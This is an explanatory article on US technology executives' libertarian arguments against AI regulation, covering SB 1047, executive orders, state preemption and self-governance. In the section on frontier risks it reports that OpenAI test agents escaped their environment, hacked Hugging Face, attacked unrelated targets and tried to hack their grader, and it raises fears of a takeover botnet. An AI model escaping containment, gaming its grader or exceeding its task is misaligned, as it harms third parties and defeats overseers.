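# Technology executives and AI deregulation in the United States

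## Who is involved and what they disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation became a national political issue in the United States in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, a group of American technology executives and investors has argued, largely on libertarian grounds, that government should not regulate how companies build AI models. Its best-known members are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and David Sacks. They have written essays, lobbied Congress and funded election campaigns, and Sacks served as President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. Other executives, including the heads of companies that build the most powerful AI systems, have asked for regulation, and a few have argued both sides.

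### Frontier models and their risks

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable". California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, defined the models it covered by a development cost of $100 million and a threshold of computing power, Quartz reported. The bill would have required developers of those models to run safety tests and build in a way to shut a model down immediately.

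One risk is that people will use such models for cyberattacks. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in 2026 because it was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, including those of banks and hospitals. Attackers can use that skill to break into the same systems that defenders use it to repair. A model with weak safeguards might also help someone make a biological weapon that they could not have made alone.

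Another danger is that humans lose control of AI and it does harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He granted that the damage was minimal, but feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That fear is one executive's extrapolation from a real incident. Sacks, who opposes government approval of models, has also called the concerns about Mythos legitimate, but he and Amodei disagree about who should deal with such risks.

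For now, AI companies mostly rely on self-governance, in which they set, apply and enforce their own safety rules without legal compulsion. Their main tool is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September 2026 that these frameworks had dealt mainly with releasing finished models and had neglected what happens during development (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

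Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are promises to a government or the public that carry no legal penalty if broken. Altman made one that same month, when he promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI in a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Amodei makes such promises too, but he told the television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with leaving AI companies to govern themselves. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) contrasts that remark with Sacks's warnings about overregulation.

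### Who can make the rules

Congress can pass a statute that binds every AI developer in the country, but it has not yet passed one on the safety of frontier models. A bill needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Many members of the Congress that takes office in January 2027 want strict AI rules, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, pointed out that their bills would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

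A president can act alone through an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies. An order cannot by itself repeal a state law. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. Under an order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023, AI developers had to tell federal officials how their models performed in safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

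Agencies work within the powers that Congress has given them. The Commerce Department matters most here. It contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Some executives fear that this agreement could become a formality. The result would be de facto licensing, where companies need government approval in practice to release a model, though no law requires it. This could arise if the officials who run the voluntary tests also control something else the company needs, such as a contract or an export permit.

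States have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety without federal permission. By June 2025 they had enacted dozens of AI laws covering issues such as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Sacks has warned of "1,200 different AI laws in the states", a figure closer to the number of bills legislators introduce in a year than to the number they pass.

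Congress can override state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Constitution allows this because valid federal law is supreme, and courts decide unclear cases. In the AI debate, a moratorium is a fixed period in which states may not pass or enforce AI laws. House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium in 2025. A preemption statute can replace state rules with federal ones, while a moratorium alone blocks state rules without replacing them. The president cannot impose either by order, but he can tell agencies to sue states or withhold some federal money.

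### What the opponents of regulation oppose

Libertarians hold that the state should protect people and property from force and fraud, and otherwise leave people free to make, trade and experiment. In the AI debate, "libertarian" describes a line of argument more than a consistent creed. Palmer Luckey campaigned for the 2025 moratorium, but his company, Anduril, makes military technology, and weapons procurement is not a free market. The argument can also allow some rules. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks for "sensible, light-touch regulation".

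People can argue for or against the moratorium on small-government grounds. Sacks called it the "correct small government position" because it would have cut the number of rules. The conservative Heritage Foundation objected that it would stop states from protecting their own citizens.

Few people in this debate oppose every new rule on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, came close at a hearing in May 2025, when he warned against regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", that chokes innovation. Yet Cruz had worked on the Take It Down Act, a law against posting intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the subject's consent. Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the same hearing that she and Cruz had worked on the bill together (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

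Opposition to rules on model development is much more common, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz shares it. People who hold this view think the law should punish a person who uses an AI model to commit fraud, not the company that trained the model. Andreessen opposed SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers before any harm occurred (Fortune, August 2024).

Someone who objects only to state rules may want strict federal ones. In 2025 Microsoft's Fred Humphries objected to the number of rulebooks, complaining of the prospect of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters at the Capitol that December that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that he preferred federal rules. If Congress blocks state rules and then fails to agree on a national standard, people who wanted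 a single set of rules will get none.

### Positions and reversals

Andreessen and Horowitz have hardly changed their position. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Their firm says it speaks for Little Tech, its name for startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. Both men have also funded a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, summarised the network's position as the belief that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt state laws. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, has a broader objection. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that fear of technological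 catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world government.

Altman has changed course more often than anyone else on the list. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). Two years later, at a hearing in the Republican-controlled Senate, he called prior government approval of models "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasts the two positions. When asked at the later hearing whether NIST should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The three executives who testified with him, from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, all said yes.

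In June 2026 Altman was still urging lawmakers to reject approval requirements and to fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules with "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time it had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments. OpenAI has not quite returned to its 2023 support for licensing, because a licence requires an official's permission and a company can pass a required test without it.

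Musk's position is harder to determine. He wrote in August 2024 that California "should probably pass" SB 1047 and that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and Fortune (2024) reported at the time that Anthropic had worked to keep the bill's legal duties from becoming too heavy. In May 2026, Trump called off an executive order on the day he was due to sign it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days' access to the most powerful models before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Semafor, citing unnamed people, reported that Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had persuaded the White House to drop the order, and the *Washington Post* reported much the same.

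Musk denied the allegation that he had lobbied, replying, "This is false." Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. The published accounts agree on Sacks, who had reportedly begun to worry the night before that a voluntary review could become compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the order's voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei has moved steadily towards more regulation. In June 2025, he called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* essay and asked instead for a federal rule that would make companies disclose how they test for danger. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. By then he wanted mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says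 government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development, though he still rejects a halt. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

For one day in September, the developers did agree. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Amodei called for slower progress, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call within hours. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than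 the public.

The agreement was more limited than it appeared. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver because rivals that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation.

| Person | Position | When it changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | Against rules on model development; for one federal law over the states | No clear change since 2023 | Gage |
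| David Sacks, investor and former White House adviser | For the moratorium in 2025; said in 2026 that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist" | May 2026: officials thought he backed the testing order until he objected | Bloomberg Government; Pigman |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | For SB 1047 in 2024; for slower development in September 2026 | May 2026: reports that he lobbied against federal testing, which he denies | Fortune; Pigman; Berkowitz |
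| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | His company made the 2025 moratorium a priority | No clear change; Meta disputes his reported part in May 2026 | Bloomberg Government; Pigman |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against state-by-state rules; prefers federal ones | No clear change | Remarks to reporters, December 2025 |
| Peter Thiel, investor | Sees fear of technology as a path to tyranny | No clear change | Interview with Douthat, June 2025 |
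| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For licensing in 2023; against prior approval in 2025; for mandatory national rules in 2026 | May 2025 and September 2026 | Fox News; Tech Brew; Stanciuc |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Against the 2025 moratorium; for disclosure rules, then mandatory testing, then limits on speed | June and September 2026, each time towards more regulation | Axios; Amodei |

### Timeline

- 16 May 2023: Altman proposes a federal licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee.
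- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the state moratorium from Trump's tax bill.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 21 May 2026: Trump calls off the signing of an order on testing frontier models.
- June 2026: Trump issues an order on voluntary government access to models before release.
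- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower frontier development; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes five principles for a federal law on frontier AI.

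## The libertarian arguments against regulating AI

Opponents of rules on AI development rely on six main arguments. Two come from economists who wrote decades before ChatGPT, and the others are responses to particular AI bills and proposals. Some of the arguments would count against almost any safety rule, while others, read closely, leave room for testing and disclosure requirements like those Congress is now considering.

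### Delay costs lives

Andreessen (2023) makes the moral argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He claims that AI can prevent many common causes of death, such as car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so slowing AI would let people die who could have been saved. He calls these deaths "a form of murder".

Calling these deaths murder requires a further premise, because many libertarians deny that anyone has a legal duty to rescue a stranger and so cannot treat a failure to save someone as murder. Andreessen could answer that a government that bans a cure forcibly stops willing people from helping each other, which is more than a failure to rescue. That is a good answer to a ban on a finished treatment, but a weaker one to a rule about testing a general-purpose model that might, years later, help someone find a treatment.

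The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Andreessen gave no estimate of the lives AI would save, so suppose it is 1 million a year. A rule that delays AI by six months then costs 500,000 lives. Suppose the same rule also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by 0.5 percentage points. On average it saves 0.005 × 100 million lives, which is also 500,000, and the rule breaks even. In general:

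Break-even cut in risk = (lives saved per year × years of delay) ÷ deaths in the catastrophe

| Lives AI would save per year | Delay | Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 months | 100 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| 10 million | 6 months | 100 million | 5 points |
| 1 million | 1 month | 100 million | 0.08 points |
| 1 million | 6 months | 1 million | 50 points |
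| 1 million | 6 months | 8 billion | 0.006 points |

Nobody knows these inputs well. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks catastrophe far-fetched will reject nearly any delay, while someone who takes human extinction seriously will accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety. The calculation also assumes that the rule delays the lifesaving uses of AI. A testing rule for new frontier models might leave existing medical systems alone, and then the delay would cause fewer deaths than the table suggests. But a rule that delays lifesaving uses without improving safety would increase deaths.

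The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about AI, makes a much more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligent AI went well, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

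The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Both limits are also break-even points for an average, which can hide a terrible risk. At the 97% limit, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies at once, and the average breaks even only because people would live so long in the unlikely event that they survived.

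Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. He finds that launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and it grows if people care less about the distant future. For many of the settings he considers, he recommends building the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. So even this argument for speed supports a delay when a safety rule would be most likely to impose one, whereas Andreessen objects to "any deceleration".

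Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He acknowledges that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. His paper still dismayed some former allies, including Haggstrom, who in *Full speed ahead* called its accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Andreessen has another argument that the public gains from speed, based on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society. But a developer may also bear only a small part of the harm it causes, so it has much less reason to consider other people's possible losses than its own when deciding how much to spend on safety. Economists usually treat that gap as a reason to regulate.

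### Regulators know too little

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer has empty space, and an estate agent knows which house has just come up for sale. No central authority can collect all of this before it goes out of date. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them need to know why. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

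Andreessen invokes Hayek in his manifesto, and the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson applies Hayek's idea to AI law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that to write good rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and software, know local roads and weather, and know how much risk each person will accept for convenience. He notes that official reports still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, despite decades of research, and he doubts that legislators can do better with generative AI. He adds that a guess is hard to undo once it becomes law.

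Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advocates permissionless innovation, meaning that people may by default try new technologies without first asking an official. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that nobody can foresee most of the ways a new product will fail, so people have to learn by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He says that this learning stops if the law requires approval before anyone tries. He would deal with harm afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He also cites a review by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of federal regulations had never been updated.

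This is a strong argument against officials deciding which AI products people need. It is weaker against safety testing, partly because Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of what is known when the knowledge is scientific. Whether a model can break into a bank's computers, or guide a novice through making a pathogen, is largely a scientific question that specialists can test. The knowledge is also not very dispersed, since a handful of companies hold most of it. Market prices won't reflect the danger, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no part in the sale.

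Hayek added that relying on experts only shifts the problem to choosing the experts. Dickinson makes a similar point about agencies, which struggle to hire AI specialists and depend on companies to explain how systems behave in use. This is a weakness in any testing regime, but it is as much a reason to require disclosure as it is to do without rules. Developers who must test a model and report the results can still decide how to build it.

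Irreversible harm is a harder case for Thierer. He accepts that trial and error only works if people survive the errors, and he makes an exception to his default. In the 2022 essay he reserved the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, *or* directly threatening to life and limb" (emphasis added). In an undated *Weekend Interview* with R Street, he described the harm that justifies precaution as "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, *and* catastrophic".

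The change of one word affects when regulators could act. If any condition on the list is enough, a small chance of a catastrophe could justify a rule. If a harm must meet every condition, regulators would have to wait until disaster was both likely and imminent, when a testing requirement would probably come too late. Thierer said that autonomous weapons met the 2022 version, and he also accepted limits on nuclear and chemical technology. He thought that the vast majority of AI was nothing like this, but he was writing six months before ChatGPT's release. His exception leaves room for rules on a few very dangerous models, if such models exist.

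Thierer replies that precaution can miss dangers as well as invent them, since a regulator who writes rules in advance will not anticipate every failure. He adds that excessive caution harms people too, though its victims are harder to see. He says that America regulated nuclear power "out of existence", and Andreessen also blames precaution for the lost reactors. How far the history of nuclear power and other industries supports these arguments is an empirical question. The disagreement is also partly about words. *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything*, a 2017 Technology Liberation Front post, conceded that neither side had a widely shared definition of technological harm.

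### Incumbents capture the rules

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The state can raise a company's profits by taxing, subsidising or restricting others. Each company in an industry has a lot to gain from such favours, while each voter loses only a little and has no reason to organise. Economists now associate Stigler with the idea of "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

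Stigler thought that established companies would often rather have a barrier against newcomers than a cash subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline to start since Congress created it in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

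Critics of AI regulation expect large AI companies to do the same. Thierer describes a "regulatory moat" protecting them from competitors. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators passed hurriedly to head off a stricter ballot measure. Industry lobbyists helped soften the law, and state officials predicted that small companies would bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson grants that the law still expanded people's rights.

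Small companies suffer because some compliance costs do not depend on size. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $2 million a year for lawyers, testing and paperwork. Legislators could exempt smaller companies, such as those with revenue below $500 million.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $10 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
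| Mid-sized company | $600 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Giant | $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Without the exemption, the startup's burden as a share of revenue would be 10,000 times the giant's. The exempt startup pays nothing, which gives it a slight advantage. A company owes $2 million once its revenue passes $500 million, but that is only 0.4% of its revenue. This jump would matter more if the rule cost $50 million.

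Unlike a revenue threshold, a threshold based on training cost would cover a new company that has almost no sales but raises enough money to train a very dangerous model. For a company that spent $100 million on one model, the threshold in SB 1047, another $2 million would be a modest addition. State legislators have since used thresholds in other AI laws, so whether safety rules crush startups depends on how legislators write them.

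Judging by Stigler's own figures, politicians seem quite willing to favour small companies. When the federal government allocated quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. Exemptions for startups are therefore politically realistic, but Little Tech can also seek favours of its own.

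A useful rule can still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective protects patients, but large companies can afford to provide it more easily than small ones. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding from Stigler that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. It sometimes is, so each rule has to be assessed individually.

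Leaving AI unregulated would not keep the market open either. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but running it for one more customer costs little, so the largest producer has the lowest average cost. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, where one or a few companies can serve everyone most cheaply. They warned that this concentration could itself increase regulatory capture, but also that fierce competition may push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. They proposed keeping the market open to challengers while regulating the leading developers somewhat like utilities.

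Stigler's theory also applies to companies that want fewer rules. In September 2026, Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and they may well have had that motive. But an investor with stakes in AI startups also has a financial interest in whether Congress blocks state laws, and neither side's motive proves that its preferred policy is bad.

### Punish misuse and leave development alone

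Andreessen Horowitz proposes that the law regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published on the firm's website in January 2025, Perault (2025) argued that governments have long taken this approach to technology. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not create separate rules for making hammers. Congress also put no burdens on TCP/IP, which computers use to exchange data, or on the protocols behind websites and email. People who broke the law over the internet were still liable.

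Perault adds that existing law already covers most harms from AI. Fraud and discrimination, for example, are illegal whether or not they involve AI. In his view, rules on development would therefore burden startups without making criminals more liable. He favors better enforcement instead, for example by training prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI. Dickinson reaches a similar conclusion from the common law, whose general rules on fraud and injury have adapted to earlier inventions.

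This argument is persuasive for ordinary fraud. Police can find and courts can punish a criminal who clones someone's voice to steal money, and a rule about model training would add little. But the historical claim is too broad. American law requires drug companies to prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and Thierer accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology because misuse could be so dangerous. Legislators have to decide whether to regulate frontier models before release, as they do drugs, or to treat them like ordinary tools and punish only misuse.

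The internet protocols are not a very good guide to that question. TCP/IP only moves data from one machine to another, whereas an AI agent can take a goal, choose steps towards it and do something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and no customer had told them to break in. Perault's approach depends on identifying who misused the product, and in that case there was no user to blame.

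Courts could still hold the developer responsible. Someone who suffered a loss might sue for negligence, and Thierer counts lawsuits among the remedies he prefers. But a court deciding whether a company had tested its agents carefully enough would be judging how the company developed them. It would do so case by case, after the damage, rather than through a rule set in advance. Many libertarians would prefer that, since the company pays only if it hurts someone.

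Liability, however, is limited by what a company can pay. If a catastrophe killed 100 million people and a court awarded $1 million for each death, the damages would total $100 trillion, more than any company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters the worst outcomes less than it deters ordinary accidents. Criminal penalties are similarly weak deterrents to a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. A safeguard inside the model could still stop him, but the developer has to put it there before release.

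Defenders of Perault's position can reply that nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous, and that a broad rule would cover thousands of harmless ones. This is a fair criticism of badly written definitions, but it is not a reason for the law to ignore a model that has already shown a dangerous ability in testing.

### China would take the lead

Andreessen wrote that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Thierer (2023) developed the argument in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for R Street. He argues that a treaty to pause AI development would fail because no government will stop while its adversaries continue, and that a country that paused alone would fall behind. He concludes that the United States should keep its capabilities level with its rivals' while it talks to them about particular dangers.

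Thierer was writing mainly about bans, pauses and a global regulator. Opponents of AI regulation often apply the argument to any American rule, including requirements to publish test results, but it is much weaker when extended that far. How much of its lead a company would lose depends on the size of the lead and how long the rule delays the company. If American developers led by six months, a 30-day review before release would use up at most a sixth of the lead, and the loss might be smaller because a company can keep training its next model during the review. A two-year ban on training would last four times as long as the lead.

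Some rules might protect America's lead over China in AI. A law that made developers guard their models better could slow China down by making it harder to steal a finished model instead of spending years building one. Winning the race helps if the danger is that an adversary will have better weapons, but an American system could cause humans to lose control of AI as easily as a Chinese one could.

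China regulates AI too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares seven jurisdictions against 15 policies that would help governments learn about AI risks. As of February 2025, China had fully adopted three of them (registration of models, labels on AI-made content and protection for whistleblowers) and partly adopted six more. The United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety, and had proposed parts of two others. This undercuts the argument that regulation would bind American companies while Chinese ones went unregulated. But the comparison counts policies and does not measure how much they slow companies down. It also does not cover most American lawmaking after February 2025.

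### Wait for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should not write new rules for AI until they understand its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can do with existing computer systems. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 1.2% chance with a chatbot, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. He reasons that existing law already handles existing risks, and that talk of additional ones still rests on "research questions and hypotheticals".

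People outside libertarian circles have also argued that AI regulation should be based on evidence. Newsom called for "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, and the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren made a similar criticism of the bill. The idea is appealing because a law costs money even if the danger it addresses is imaginary.

Casper and colleagues reply that legislators who wait for evidence before they act may wait a long time, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their systems and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

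Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing evidence. They argue that process rules would also cost less, since the leading developers have already promised to do much of what these rules would require.

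They also question who is asking for more evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent call for evidence by 17 researchers, warned against highly committal policy without strong evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies such as Databricks and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.

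Readers had a right to know this, but the failure to disclose it does not make the article wrong. Twelve of the authors were not on the list, and the article supported incident reporting and a registry. The count is also not evidence about Casado, whose employer was always public. Casper and colleagues' lengthy comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is limited too. Cigarette companies asked for more proof after scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while the evidence in 2024 that AI could cause mass deaths was much weaker.

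Opponents argue more convincingly that process rules usually expand. A reporting duty needs an agency to receive the reports, and officials who see something alarming will want the power to act on it. Casper and colleagues answer that this would be democracy working properly, since the information would have persuaded people. That won't reassure libertarians who expect industry to capture the agency. Sacks reportedly had a similar worry about the May 2026 testing order.

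Casado's premise is also out of date. He wrote more than a year before Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The added risk is no longer hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks, and people who wanted evidence before regulating now have some. How much AI adds to the danger of biological weapons is harder to establish, because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment.

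### Do the opponents follow their own principles?

In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "statism" and "central planning" among his enemies, but he also praises Project Independence, President Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000. He insists that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy. Meyer (2023) rejected that claim the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Inconsistency does not make Andreessen's arguments wrong, but if opponents of regulation welcome government power when it helps their companies, self-interest may explain their position better than libertarian principle does.

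Federal override of state AI laws is the most disputed case. Libertarians can defend it by arguing that developers sell the same model everywhere, so a Californian rule about training affects customers in Texas who never voted for it. In May 2025, Thierer and Kevin Frazier called on Congress to take preemption seriously. According to Dickinson, they noted that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI-related bills in four months. *The high price of regulating AI*, an article reposted by Thierer's institute, R Street, describes the state laws as a rejection of permissionless innovation.

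Hayek's reasoning gives libertarians grounds to object to replacing state AI rules with federal law. If nobody knows the best rule, it makes sense to let 50 states try different ones and learn from the results. A detailed federal code would require the kind of central foresight that Hayek thought impossible, and lobbyists would have only one legislature to win over. A federal law that merely stopped states from regulating would avoid the problem of central planning, but it would also prevent states from testing different rules.

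Conservatives are also divided. Sacks and the Heritage Foundation disagreed over the moratorium, and their split reflects a wider disagreement about technology. Some social conservatives want government to steer technology for the good of families. In February 2025 Thierer attacked one of their statements, the *Future for the Family* manifesto, in an essay on its "radicalism" that is listed among his writings at Technology Liberation Front.

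Public contracts are easier to reconcile with libertarian principle. Most libertarians think that national defence is a proper job of the state, and an army has to buy its equipment from someone. A company can therefore sell AI to the Pentagon and oppose rules on private customers without contradicting itself. Such sales do, however, give officials leverage over the company, because a large customer can ask for things that no law requires.

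Subsidies are much harder to defend, since the state takes the money from taxpayers by force and gives it to a favoured business. Stigler put them first on his list of what industries seek from government. The usual argument for them is national security, which for AI means competition with China. Stigler had heard the same argument for the oil import quotas, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He wrote that this argument would provoke "uproarious laughter at the Petroleum Club", and that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply and left the profits with the Treasury.

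## Why self-governance might work, and why it might fail

A company that governs itself still faces outside pressure. Customers can leave, insurers can raise premiums, victims can sue, employees can quit and legislators can threaten a new law. If these pressures make safety profitable, a statute may add little except paperwork. Self-governance also has the advantage that developers know their models better than any official does and can change an internal rule in a day.

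### The pressures on companies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball expects reputation to matter a great deal to frontier developers, because they hope to automate office work for large corporate customers, some of them in regulated industries. A bank that lets AI agents handle its accounts, for example, will want to know how the developer tested them. Ball thinks an official safety certificate could influence developers far more than an ordinary fine.

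Customers mostly pay for safeguards that protect themselves. A hospital will pay extra for a model that keeps patient records private, because a leak would hurt the hospital. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to make a pathogen. Catastrophes are also rare, so a developer may be careless for years without giving its customers a reason to complain.

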